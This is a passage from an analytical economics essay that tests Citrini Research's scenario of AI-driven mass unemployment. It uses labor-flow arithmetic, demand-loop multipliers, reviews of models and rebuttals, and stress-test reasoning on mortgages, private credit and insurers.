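next month's unemployment rate = u + s(1 − u) − fu

The middle term adds people who lose jobs, and the last term subtracts people who find them. The rate stops moving when the two are equal, which happens at

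u = s / (s + f)

If s is 1.2% and f is 25%, the formula gives 0.012 / 0.262, or about 4.6%. In a labor force of 1,000 people, 46 are unemployed and 954 have jobs. Each month about 11 workers lose their jobs and about 11 unemployed people find one, so the rate holds steady.

Suppose unemployment reaches 10.2% in a scenario, as it does in Citrini's. If f stays at 25%, s has to rise to 2.84%, about 2.4 times as high. If s stays at 1.2%, f has to fall to about 10.6%, so that only one unemployed person in nine or ten finds work each month instead of one in four. Many combinations of smaller changes in both rates would also produce 10.2%.

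According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 1.56 million of the 163.2 million people in the US who were employed in September were unemployed in October, so s was 0.96%. Of the 7.1 million people who were unemployed in September, 1.87 million had found work by October, so f was 26.2%. The formula gives an unemployment rate of 3.5%, but the actual rate was 4.1%.

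The gap arises because the equation leaves out people who move in and out of the labor force. Of those who came back in October, about 26% started by looking for work and 74% went straight into jobs. A fuller calculation applies these shares to people who leave the labor force. It adds 26% of the workers who leave to s, counting them as future job seekers, and 74% of the unemployed people who stop looking to f, since they will eventually return directly to a job. That makes s 1.75% and f 42.4%, and unemployment settles at 4.0%, the rate for November.

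Most scenarios can use the simple version, as long as the author measures changes from that version's 3.5% starting point. On October's figures, reaching 10.2% takes an s of 3.0%, about three times the current level, or an f of 8.4%. Averaging several months first is safer, because s fell from 0.98% in June to 0.78% in July (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) even though the economy changed little.

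If firms dismiss the 4 million office workers in the middle column evenly over 19 months, s rises by 0.13 points and unemployment in the equation settles about half a point higher. In the high column, 29 million dismissals roughly double s, but unemployment rises only to 6.7%, well below Citrini's figure.

That result looks reassuring only because f is held constant. If 29 million office jobs disappear while unemployment rises by only 5 or 6 million people, employers must have created about 23 million other jobs in 19 months, roughly as many as American employers added in the whole of the 2010s. An author who holds f constant is therefore making a very optimistic assumption about new work, perhaps without noticing.

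So the number to argue about is f, and there is a little evidence on it. Finding a new job takes about five weeks longer in occupations exposed to AI, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At an f of 26.2%, the average spell of unemployment lasts 1/f, or 3.8 months. Five more weeks would make it five months and lower f to about 20%. If every unemployed person faced that delay, unemployment would settle a full percentage point higher with no extra layoffs. So far the delay applies only to people in exposed occupations, so the actual effect must be much smaller.

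### From 4.4% to 10.2%

When Citrini Research published its memo in February 2026, 7.6 million people, or 4.4% of the US labor force of 170.5 million, were unemployed (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). If the labor force stays the same size, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by 9.8 million, to 17.4 million, for the rate to reach 10.2%. Over 28 months, that is an increase of 350,000 a month.

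Unemployment rose almost exactly that fast in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Between December 2007 and October 2009, the number of unemployed Americans rose from about 7.6 million to 15.4 million, also about 350,000 a month. The labor force was smaller then, so the unemployment rate rose a little faster, by 0.23 points a month against 0.21 in the memo. On average, the memo describes a rise about as fast as in the last financial crisis, but lasting six months longer. That is severe, but close to what the American labor market has already been through.

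The average understates the pace now required, however, because unemployment fell between February and November 2026 and the whole rise has to fit into the remaining 19 months. Unemployment would have to grow by 560,000 people, or 0.33 percentage points, a month. In the worst eight months of the financial crisis, from September 2008 to May 2009, the rate rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, or 0.41 points a month. The memo's scenario now requires a pace closer to that of those eight months than to the crisis average, for more than twice as long.

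These are net figures, and many more people move between jobs and unemployment each month. About 1.6 million Americans went from a job to unemployment in October, and slightly more went from unemployment to a job. An extra 560,000 a month is about a third of either flow, so a fairly modest change in layoffs or hiring can start a rise in unemployment. Sustaining the rise is harder because the number of people finding jobs each month grows with unemployment, unless f keeps falling.

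### A layoff wave and a hiring freeze

The same unemployment rate can come from firms dismissing people or ceasing to hire. Both cases in the table start from 4.6% unemployment in a labor force of 170 million, but one raises s and the other lowers f.

| | Layoff wave | Hiring freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Workers losing jobs each month (s) | 2.84% | 1.2% |
| Unemployed people finding jobs each month (f) | 25% | 10.6% |
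| People losing jobs in the first month | 4.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Average time out of work, eventually | 4 months | 9.5 months |
| Unemployment after 3 months | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| Unemployment after 12 months | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Unemployment in the end | 10.2% | 10.2% |

A wave of layoffs raises new claims for unemployment benefits within weeks. A hiring freeze barely changes them, because no more people than usual lose their jobs and most graduates looking for a first job can't claim benefits. The early signs of a freeze are fewer hires and longer job searches, which affect new graduates first. A state that watched only claims could miss a freeze for months, and its fund would then have to support people for more than twice as long.

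Whether firms dismiss people or hire fewer of them may depend on the price of AI. In Fofanah's simulation, with AI at 70% of a human wage, dismissals accounted for 7.2 of the 12.2 jobs that people lost, and reduced hiring for the other 5. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but AI took so many of the openings that unemployment rose by 9.2 points, compared with 4.1 at the lower price. That larger rise depends heavily on the simulation's design, in which AI finds every opening instantly, people search slowly, and wages can't fall. A real firm would also have little reason to choose software that cost the same as a person. It is more believable that firms won't pay to dismiss someone when the saving is small, so expensive AI is more likely to fill vacancies than to replace current workers.

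In late 2026 the US had low hiring and few layoffs. Lichtenberg reports that employers hired 3.4% of their workforce in September and laid off 1%, and that new benefit claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Hires include people who move from one job to another, and those moves can decline without hurting the unemployed, who were still finding work at a rate of 26% a month in October. A scenario that treated the low hiring as the start of a freeze would therefore set f far too low.

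In Citrini Research's memo, hiring is weak throughout 2026 and a wave of layoffs follows, with benefit claims reaching 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about two and a half times the recent average. If s rose in the same proportion and f stayed where it is, unemployment would settle at about 8.4%. If every job search also took five weeks longer, it would settle at 10.6%, slightly above the memo's 10.2%. Unemployment could therefore reach the memo's figure without a complete halt to hiring, but claims would have to stay near 487,000 for most of a year, and the memo gives that number only once.

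## Whether lost wages feed further job losses

So far the calculation has counted only people whose own work AI takes over. When they spend less, other people lose their jobs too, which reduces spending again. On most reasonable assumptions, this loop makes the first losses about a fifth to two-fifths larger and then dies out, though Citrini Research expects it to have "no natural brake".

### Where $30 million of lost pay goes

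The example firm in the memo cuts its pay bill by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI. The other $15 million goes to the firm's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. All $30 million still goes to someone, so demand falls only to the extent that the new recipients spend or invest less of it than the workers did.

They probably do spend less. Assume, as before, that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 30, and that AI suppliers spend 80 cents on chips, electricity, buildings and their own staff. If the owners keep the whole $15 million, the sum looks like this:

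| | Change in income | Share spent | Change in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | −$30 million | 90% | −$27 million |
| AI suppliers | +$15 million | 80% | +$12 million |
| Owners | +$15 million | 30% | +$4.5 million |
| **Total** | **0** | | **−$10.5 million** |

All three percentages are assumptions. The percentage for workers is too high at first, because well-paid people can live on their savings for a while. It becomes more realistic if they never earn their old pay again.

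### The loop gain

Let m be the demand lost for each dollar of lost pay, here 10.5/30, or 0.35. Let k be the further pay that firms cut for each dollar of demand they lose. If wages equal about half of a business's sales and it cuts them in proportion to lost sales, k is about 0.5. The product mk is the loop gain, the further pay lost for each dollar of lost pay after one pass through the loop.

The first $30 million of lost pay cuts demand by $10.5 million, so other firms cut pay by $5.25 million. That cuts demand by another $1.84 million and pay by $0.92 million. Each turn is 17.5% the size of the one before, and they add up to

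total lost pay = first loss × 1 / (1 − mk)

which is 30/0.825, or $36.4 million, about 1.21 times the first loss.

This calculation is slightly too optimistic because it uses the same m on every turn, as if AI suppliers and owners gained each time. When a restaurant lays off a waiter because it has fewer diners, nobody else receives the waiter's pay, and the restaurant's owner loses income too. If each dollar of lost sales costs workers and owners 50 cents each, together they cut their spending by 60 cents. Total lost pay then comes to $43.1 million, or 1.44 times the first loss.

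The middle estimate in the previous section was 4 million office jobs lost by June 2028. A multiple of 1.21 adds about 850,000 job losses, or twice as many if the later losses fall on shop and restaurant staff who earn half as much as the office workers did.

### What "no natural brake" would require

Losses continue without dying out only if the loop gain is at least one. With m at 0.35, firms would have to cut $2.86 of pay for every dollar of sales they lost. If AI suppliers and owners spent nothing, m would be 0.9, and firms would still have to cut $1.11.

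A single firm can cut more pay than it has lost in sales. In the memo, ServiceNow dismisses 15% of its staff when its growth merely slows, and Goldman's finding that companies tend to automate in slowdowns suggests that real firms sometimes act this way. But a firm that does this is again replacing people with AI. AI suppliers and owners receive the difference, which lowers m. Some of those jobs would have gone a year or two later anyway.

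Fear is more likely to produce a high loop gain. Citrini Research assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. But white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending in its memo, so if 2% of them stopped, the total would fall by only 1.5%. For the larger drop, either the people who lose their jobs must have spent more than twice as much as a typical office worker, or colleagues who keep their jobs must be cutting back too. If fear doubled the $27 million cut in workers' spending, m would be 1.25 and total lost pay would be about 2.7 times the first loss. That would be a deep recession, but the loop gain would still be only 0.63, and people would probably stop cutting back once they had saved enough to feel safe.

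Unemployment can keep rising even when the loop gain is low if AI keeps improving, because each improvement causes new first losses. The memo doesn't separate this process from the loop. In its scenario, firms spend their savings on AI, AI improves, and the firms can then lay off more people. That would happen even in a boom, since it doesn't depend on anyone spending less. A scenario's author should include AI progress in the yearly path of first losses and use the loop only to multiply those losses.

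### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason why firms may keep laying off workers even if they can all see that layoffs reduce demand for what they sell. Each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker but bears only part of the lost demand.

One of their numerical examples has seven identical firms in one industry. Scaled to a task that costs $100 when a person does it, it works as follows:

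1. AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70.
2. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits and is $70 worse off.
3. Workers spend half their income on this industry's goods, so the industry loses $35 of sales.
4. All seven firms sell at the same price and share sales equally. The firm that automated loses $5, and its six rivals lose $30 between them.
5. Each further task is harder to hand to AI. The extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last.

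A firm acting alone gains $65 from automating a task, before that extra cost, so it stops when the extra cost reaches $65. By then it has automated 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. In general, with s for the saving per task, ℓ for the demand lost per task, N for the number of firms and h for how steeply the extra cost rises,

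share automated by firms acting alone = (s − ℓ/N) / h

share that is best for all the firms together = (s − ℓ) / h

Workers' income falls by 45.5% in the first case and 24.5% in the second. The firms also lose out, getting only about a quarter of the extra profit they could have made by holding back together. A promise to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm does best at 65% whatever its rivals do.

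The gap between the two shares widens with the number of firms, and there is no gap for a monopolist. It also widens if AI produces more per task than a person, because each firm then tries to take sales from the others and none succeeds. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate but don't close the gap.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by whether they bring firms back to the level that is best for them together.

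| Policy | Effect in the model | Closes the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Displaced workers recover more of their income | Partly |
| Universal basic income | Everyone gets the same payment, so the gain from automating a task stays the same | No |
| Tax on profits | Takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates | No |
| Shares for workers | Some profit returns as workers' spending | Partly |
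| Bargaining | Any firm gains by breaking the agreement | No |
| Tax on each automated task | The firm pays for the sales that its rivals lose | Yes |

In the example, the right tax is $30 a task. Benefits paid only to displaced workers also do better than a basic income here, because they work the same way as retraining. The comparison ignores the policies' other effects, such as keeping people out of poverty.

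So far, owners in the model have spent none of their profits on the industry's goods. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend some, the gap narrows but doesn't close. In the example, if owners spend half their profits on those goods, the same share workers spend of their income, each firm automates 61% of its tasks instead of 65%, which is still far above the 35% that is best for all the firms together. In a simpler version, where every task is equally easy to automate, owners replace all the lost demand if they spend at least ℓ/s of the saving, which is half with these numbers. If the lost demand exceeds the saving, even spending the whole saving isn't enough.

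In the economy as a whole, the lost demand is easier to replace. Owners can spend in other industries or invest. In the model, the $30 a task that goes to AI suppliers never comes back as demand, but actual suppliers spend most of what they receive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. Such a model would also include the industries where owners and AI suppliers spend their money, so the problem could be larger or smaller.

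The model has no feedback loop because firms choose once, and a firm that loses sales doesn't respond by automating more. In the terms used above, the model has an m, but k is zero. It also holds output fixed, so lost demand lowers prices rather than causing unsold goods or more layoffs. The paper is a good argument that competing firms may automate more than is good for them, but it doesn't support the claim of a spiral.

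One suggested sign that lost wages are feeding further job losses is that profits fall while firms are laying off many people. But *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Bank of America Institute analysts who found profits gaining on wages in February 2026.

### The Citadel Securities rebuttal

Frank Flight's *2026 global intelligence crisis* (Citadel Securities, 2026), the best-known reply to the memo, came out two days after it and begins with current data. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. If mass layoffs were close, the share of people who used AI at work every day should have been rising sharply, but it was steady.

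Flight also argues that even if AI helps to improve itself, companies won't necessarily adopt it faster. Earlier technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as the remaining users had less to gain and reorganizing proved expensive. Adoption is also limited by computing power. AI would need orders of magnitude more of it to do most office work, and that demand would push up the price of computing. Firms would stop replacing people where AI came to cost more than a person.

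The remaining arguments are about demand:

- Firms that produce more cheaply either cut their prices, which leaves customers with more to spend, or earn higher profits, which they can invest.
- If output rises, the national accounts require consumption, investment, government spending or net exports to rise with it. Output can't surge while demand collapses.
- Owners consume less of each extra dollar than workers do, but some of their money is still spent, invested or taxed.
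- Democratic governments would probably step in with regulation and spending before the worst happened.
- People's wants grow with their incomes. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that productivity would bring a 15-hour working week by the early 21st century. He was right about productivity, but people chose to consume far more instead of working far less.

Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump in demand would require much faster AI adoption, almost complete replacement of labor, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing power, all at the same time.

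### Replies to the rebuttal

The accounting argument works against the memo's claim about "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's term for output that never circulates through the real economy. Albrecht answers in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is income to somebody, and that the memo doesn't explain where the money went. But the accounts balance in a slump too. If people spend less, firms produce less, and spending and output are equal again at a lower level. An accounting rule can't show which level the economy will settle at. That takes a model, and the memo doesn't have one, as Noah Smith pointed out in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* on his blog Noahpinion.

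*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which AI can cause a slump even when it comes nowhere near replacing all labor. The model divides the population into workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, the richest tenth, who own the machines and like to accumulate wealth. AI increases the share of tasks that machines do, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43%. That is enough to raise what the economy could produce by 10%.

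The outcome depends on the central bank. If the bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output ends up 7% lower than before AI, and workers consume about 12% less. Firms invest no more than before, because the prospect of weak sales offsets the appeal of automating. If the bank instead does whatever full employment requires, output rises by the full 10%, and workers eventually consume more than before, even though their share of the total is smaller.

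So a shift of three percentage points can cause a slump if policymakers do nothing, which is a much weaker condition than Citadel's five. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they call their numbers highly speculative. Their result also gives Citrini Research little support, because even in the bad case output settles at a new level and the losses stop.

The argument from human wants depends on who has the money. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that very rapid progress would offer people such attractive new things that they would spend even while prices were falling. That seems right for people who have an income. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes the opposite extreme, in which most people can't afford what firms produce and the few who can already have all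 they want. Firms would then cut production and investment. Nobody knows how close the rich are to having all they want, but there is no sign yet that they have run out of uses for their money, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into data centers.

History is less reassuring than Flight suggests, although it doesn't support the memo. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. New technology can evidently leave workers no better off for decades. But the British economy kept growing, so stagnant wages did not set off a collapse in demand.

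### A model with rich and poor households

A more detailed model would let households differ in wealth as well as in how they earn their living, since people with no savings have to cut their spending as soon as their income falls. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses such a model, in which households move between low-skilled and high-skilled work over time and save in case they earn less later.

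In the pessimistic scenario, AI takes over low-skilled tasks, makes old equipment obsolete and makes it harder to move up to skilled work. Total consumption is 51% lower than it would be without automation. In the optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity more and displaces fewer people. Total consumption is 18% higher, but low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17% less.

With the same amount of automation as in the pessimistic case, consumption nearly doubles if we assume that AI helps people move up into skilled work instead of keeping them out of it. Bayraktar has no data to settle which assumption is right. A rough comparison with US figures puts the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

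Prices and wages adjust freely in Bayraktar's model, so it has no slump of the kind that Citrini Research describes, and its results are not evidence of a demand loop. The title of an earlier version, *The Demand Externality of Automation*, could suggest otherwise, but in the July revision Bayraktar warns against blaming the fall in consumption on weak demand alone. In the model, low-skilled workers lose and high-skilled workers gain, the reverse of Citrini's memo. That difference affects m. When highly paid people lose their jobs, more pay disappears per job, but they can draw on savings, so at first they cut their spending by less for each dollar lost.

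### The brakes, and when they could fail

Several things slow the loop, mostly by lowering m. The table shows the memo's firm recalculated with one change at a time and k held at 0.5.

| Change | m | Total lost pay as a multiple of the first loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Customers get the $15 million as lower prices and spend 90% of it | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Benefits replace 30% of the lost pay | 0.08 | 1.04 |
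| Half of what AI suppliers spend goes abroad | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| AI suppliers and owners spend nothing | 0.90 | 1.82 |

**Falling prices.** If competition forces firms to pass their savings on, the loop from lost wages to further job losses almost stops, because customers spend far more of the money than owners would. This effect disappears where firms can keep their prices up, and it weakens if falling prices make people's debts harder to repay, which belongs with the effects on credit. So far AI has mostly pushed prices up. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that demand from AI has raised costs over the past two years and that these higher costs are now reaching the prices of consumer electronics.

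**Benefits.** In this example, benefits that replaced 39% of the lost pay would prevent any fall in demand, because AI suppliers and owners are also spending more. But US states cap unemployment benefits, so a product manager on $180,000 gets back only a small part of her salary, and in most states the payments stop after about six months. If she then drives for Uber on a quarter of her old pay, she usually gets no benefits, because she has a job. Citrini Research is right that governments designed these programs for temporary job losses. Congress can extend benefits, as it has in past recessions, but it has to act in time.

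Owners who don't consume their profits can still create demand by investing them. According to Liberty Street Economics, six big AI companies committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025. In the memo, the largest data-center owners are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the money no longer circulates. Some of it leaves the country, though, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. Investment can also stop suddenly. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, considers AI spending fragile and thinks that high share prices have so far done more to support demand. If so, a fall in share prices could weaken both consumption and investment.

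Interest rate cuts can stop lost wages from causing further job losses if they keep up demand for the things laid-off workers used to buy, or for something else that people can make. Citrini Research dismisses rate cuts because they can't change the fact that an AI agent does a product manager's work for $200 a month, but they could keep up demand without bringing her job back.

The central bank may still struggle. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, AI reduces the demand for labor, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank could then face weak hiring and high inflation at once, and hesitate to cut interest rates. A week before his reply to Citrini, Flight similarly argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026) that the near-term danger is higher inflation, because of AI investment, lower immigration and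 tariffs.

A second problem comes later in Fornaro and Wolf's model, once the investment boom ends. Weak consumer spending then lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly below zero, and a central bank can't easily cut rates that far. A central bank also can't aim its support at the part of the economy that AI has hit, as Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) note in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper. Lower rates might set off a housing boom before they helped workers in accounting. Fornaro and Wolf suggest adding employment subsidies or payroll tax cuts, which raise workers' income while holding down prices.

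**The cost of computing** is probably the weakest of the brakes. In the earlier example of the $40 report, the price of AI would have to rise more than sevenfold, from $4 to $30, before the firm went back to the employee. So far the price has been falling fast. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow the spread of AI, particularly for long tasks that use a lot of computing power, but only a severe shortage could reverse it.

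Firms might also replace machines with people if a slump made wages fall far enough. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, studies a related shift from machines to workers after a rise in interest rates. Models in which everyone owns shares exaggerate this shift, because falling profits make people poorer and more willing to work for less. When the model separates workers from owners, workers hold out for higher pay, and firms replace far fewer machines with people.

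## How job losses spread through credit, house prices and markets

The loop between lost wages and lost sales probably dies out by itself. The crash in Citrini Research's memo depends on another loop, in which people and companies default on their debts and lenders react in ways that cause more defaults.

### Losses, and reactions to losses

Stress-testers separate the first-round losses that lenders take when borrowers default from the second-round effects of how lenders respond. In the second round, banks lend less and funds sell assets, so prices fall and more borrowers default.

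The small bank in the earlier example had lent $10 billion. At 10% unemployment it ended the year with $500 million of capital, $100 million less than its supervisor required. Suppose the requirement is 6% of its loans, and the bank would otherwise have kept its lending at $10 billion. If it can't raise more capital, it can comply by shrinking its lending to $8.3 billion, for which $500 million is enough. The $100 million shortfall therefore cuts credit to households and firms by $1.7 billion.

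Each dollar of missing capital removes about $17 of lending. If each dollar of withdrawn lending causes two cents of new loan losses, each round of losses is about a third the size of the one before, and an initial shortfall of $100 million grows to $150 million in total. At six cents, the loop gain reaches one, meaning each round is as large as the one before and the losses continue without shrinking.

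None of this happens while the bank has spare capital. At 6% unemployment, its earnings covered its losses, so it had no reason to lend less. Financial feedback can be absent in a mild recession and strong in a somewhat worse one. An author who multiplies all losses by the same number will miss this difference.

### The Bank of England's exercise

A supervisor can ask firms how they would react. In the world's first exercise of this kind, the Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and the clearing houses that stand between traders.

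In the scenario, which lasted ten business days, geopolitical tensions suddenly worsened and investors sold both safe and risky assets. Yields on gilts, the UK government's bonds, rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra interest on sound companies' bonds rose by 1.3 points. A mid-sized hedge fund failed. The Bank gave the firms a day-by-day account of events and paths for about 40 market prices.

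In the first round, each firm worked out its losses and reported what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and found that firms' plans were often incompatible. Many funds expected to raise cash through repo, short-term loans secured on bonds. Banks were willing to renew existing repo for almost all of these clients but would increase lending to fewer than one in five. They had the money but worried that clients might fail.

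The Bank then made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had said they would do. It raised companies' borrowing costs further, made repo harder to get, and asked the firms again how they would respond. Most banks now planned to hold at least 20% fewer corporate bonds for clients who wanted to sell.

The most revealing result was a chain of sales that began with pension schemes:

1. Falling bond prices triggered £94 billion of margin calls, demands for extra collateral on loans and derivatives. Pension schemes, insurers and the funds that invest for pension schemes with borrowed money owed nearly all of it.
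2. Most of them pledged bonds instead of selling them. But the leveraged pension funds had used up much of their reserves, and asked the schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild them.
3. To find the money, many schemes withdrew from corporate bond funds, which had to sell about £7 billion of assets, roughly half of them in sterling markets.
4. Banks were prepared to hold only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that.

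The pension-related sales alone could nearly fill that capacity, and insurers and other investors were selling too. The Bank concluded that the market could "jump to illiquidity", meaning that prices would have to fall very fast to attract buyers.

The gilt market coped better, partly because pension funds had built up larger reserves after a crisis in 2022. Sales still used up 70% of what banks were willing to hold before demanding better terms, and would have reached 130% if hedging had also become much harder.

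These amounts depend on the firms' positions on October 31, 2023. Hedge funds, for example, were then lending cash in the gilt repo market, but by the following year they had become large borrowers. The exercise also left out loan defaults, because banks would not know within two weeks how badly the economy would suffer. It is therefore of little use for estimating the damage from job losses, but an author can copy its method. The author works out who loses money in a scenario, what each of them would sell and who would buy it, then lowers the prices accordingly and repeats the calculation.

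### Why many tests leave these reactions out

Most supervisory stress tests model only the first round of losses and leave out the further effects of banks' responses. The Federal Reserve's test keeps the scenario fixed however banks would respond. If the scenario changed with their responses, each bank's result would depend partly on its rivals' behavior, and the results would be harder to compare.

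Including firms' reactions is also hard. Many of the likely sellers are outside the banking system, so a test of banks alone misses them. Central banks have built models of the whole system, but the Bank of England found that these do not capture well how firms behave under stress. Asking the firms instead takes a long time. In June 2023 the Bank launched an exercise that did this, and it published the final report 17 months later. Some firms, such as private equity firms, can also refuse to take part because the Bank does not regulate them, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*.

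If a stress test leaves out forced sales, a supervisor can partly compensate by starting with a harsher scenario, in which house and share prices fall steeply. The estimate of banks' losses may then be about right, but the supervisor can't tell from the test whether the banks' own reactions would cause price falls of that size.

### A product manager's mortgage

Citrini Research asks whether mortgages to well-paid people with excellent credit are still safe. Its memo describes borrowers who put 20% down and had stable jobs when they took out their loans. The lenders did nothing wrong, but the borrowers later lost their incomes.

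Mortgage lenders usually lose money only when borrowers have both lost income and little home equity, a combination economists call the "double trigger". A borrower who can't afford the payments but has enough equity can sell the house, repay the loan and keep the rest. Most borrowers who owe more than their house is worth keep making the payments if they can afford them, because they still need somewhere to live.

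Suppose the memo's product manager, who earned $180,000 a year, bought an $800,000 house shortly before she lost her job. She put down $160,000 and borrowed $640,000 for 30 years at 6.5%. Her payments are about $48,500 a year, which was 27% of her salary but is more than the $45,000 she now earns driving for Uber. She has to sell once her savings run out, and selling costs her 6% of the price.

| | House price falls 11% | House price falls 30% |
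|---|---|---|
| Value of the house | $712,000 | $560,000 |
| Proceeds after selling costs | $669,000 | $526,000 |
| Loan to repay | $640,000 | $640,000 |
| What she has left | $29,000 | −$114,000 |

If she sells after an 11% fall in house prices, the largest in the memo, she loses most of her down payment but the lender is repaid in full. She may miss a few payments while she looks for a buyer, so late payments can increase well before lenders lose anything. After a 30% fall, selling wouldn't cover the loan. If she defaults, the lender loses at least $114,000, or 18% of the loan, before legal costs and unpaid interest. A colleague with the same mortgage who kept her job would probably keep paying.

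This borrower reaches the turning point when house prices fall by about 15%. A smaller fall is enough if she has borrowed against the house to cover living costs while looking for work, as some people do in the memo. With another $60,000 of debt, she would be $31,000 short after a fall of only 11%.

Owners who bought earlier can withstand a larger fall in prices before they owe more than their house is worth. A neighbor who paid the same price five years earlier, with the same kind of loan, would now owe about $599,000. If the house had gained 20% before losing 30%, the neighbor could still sell, repay the loan and keep $33,000. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) attributes low rates of late mortgage payments to large home equity cushions and careful lending.

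A rough calculation shows how large the mortgage losses might be. Suppose house prices fall 30% across the country, 10% of mortgage borrowers lose most of their income, and 30% owe more than their homes would sell for. If the two problems are unrelated, 3% of borrowers have both. In a $13 trillion mortgage market, an 18% loss on these borrowers' loans comes to about $70 billion. The problems would overlap more than this, because layoffs would push down prices in the cities where they happened. If every borrower who lost their income also owed more than their home would sell for, the loss would be about $230 billion.

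Second-round effects would begin when lenders sold repossessed houses. Each cheap sale lowers the value of neighboring homes, and lenders that have lost money offer fewer mortgages. Citrini Research adds that buyers in these cities work in the same threatened professions as the sellers.

Lower interest rates would work the other way. If mortgage rates fell by 1.1 percentage points, as the ten-year government bond yield does in the memo, a new buyer borrowing $640,000 would pay 11% less each month. The product manager would struggle to refinance without her old salary, but cheaper mortgages would help her find a buyer. The memo's mortgage problem could become a crisis only if, despite cheaper mortgages, house prices fell by well over 11% in the places where people were losing their jobs.

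### Software loans and life insurers

The other channel starts with companies' debts, and current data support this first step. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the BIS, an organization of central banks, reports that private credit funds had lent over $500 billion to companies selling software by subscription at the end of 2025, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. This was 19% of their direct loans, and the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) also gives a share of about one-fifth. In the memo, executives at the big fund managers acknowledge software lending of only 7% to 13% of their assets, so its figures for software are not exaggerated.

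If every one of those loans lost as much as the memo's loan to Zendesk, which lenders mark down to 58 cents on the dollar, the loss would be $210 billion. This assumption is extreme because it treats every software company as failing, but the total is still less than a third of the nearly $708 billion in losses that the Federal Reserve found large banks could absorb.

The losses would fall mainly on the funds and their investors, though, and some funds have borrowed heavily. The IMF estimates that software loans may exceed 50% of investors' own money in these funds. If a fund has $100 from investors and $50 of software loans, marking those loans down to 58 cents on the dollar would erase $21, about a fifth of what the investors put in.

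Whether a fund then has to sell depends on how quickly its investors can withdraw their money. About a fifth of direct loans are in "semi-liquid" funds, which typically let investors withdraw up to 5% of the fund's net value each quarter. IMF staff tested several of these funds and found that they could pay out 5% a quarter for about 9 to 11 quarters under mild stress and 5 to 7 under a moderate shock. They would run out of cash much sooner in a severe shock, when companies draw on their credit lines and the funds can't replace their own maturing debt. In the memo, software loans begin to default in the third quarter of 2027 and the market crashes in November. The funds would therefore have to run out of cash within one or two quarters, which fits only the severe case.

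Investors in most other private credit funds can't withdraw their money early, so in Citrini Research's memo, life insurers cause the forced sales. The memo uses real, large insurers such as Athene, which merged with Apollo in 2022 and has roughly $400 billion in assets, according to interest.co.nz.

A simplified example is an insurer with $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of obligations to policyholders and $8 billion of capital. Its assets include $20 billion of private credit, a fifth of it in software loans. Regulators require capital equal to 10% of the private credit and 5% of the other assets, a total of $6 billion.

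Marking the software loans down to 58 cents on the dollar costs the insurer $1.7 billion and leaves it with $6.3 billion of capital, which is enough. Then regulators double the capital requirement on private credit to 20%. The insurer now needs $7.7 billion and is $1.3 billion short.

If the insurer can sell loans at their current value and hold the proceeds as cash, which requires no capital, each dollar of loans sold cuts its capital requirement by 20 cents, so it has to sell $6.7 billion. If buyers demand a 10% discount, the insurer also loses 10 cents of capital on each dollar of loans sold and has to sell $13.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of its remaining loans. At a 20% discount, selling doesn't help, because each sale uses up as much capital as it frees.

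Raising the requirement during a crisis could turn a manageable loss into a crash, because it forces the insurer to sell when few investors want to buy. The software losses alone don't force a sale. Regulators could phase the increase in over several years instead. American accounting rules would also slow the spread to other insurers, which can usually keep similar loans on their books near cost until they expect not to be repaid.

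### How strong the link to forced sales is

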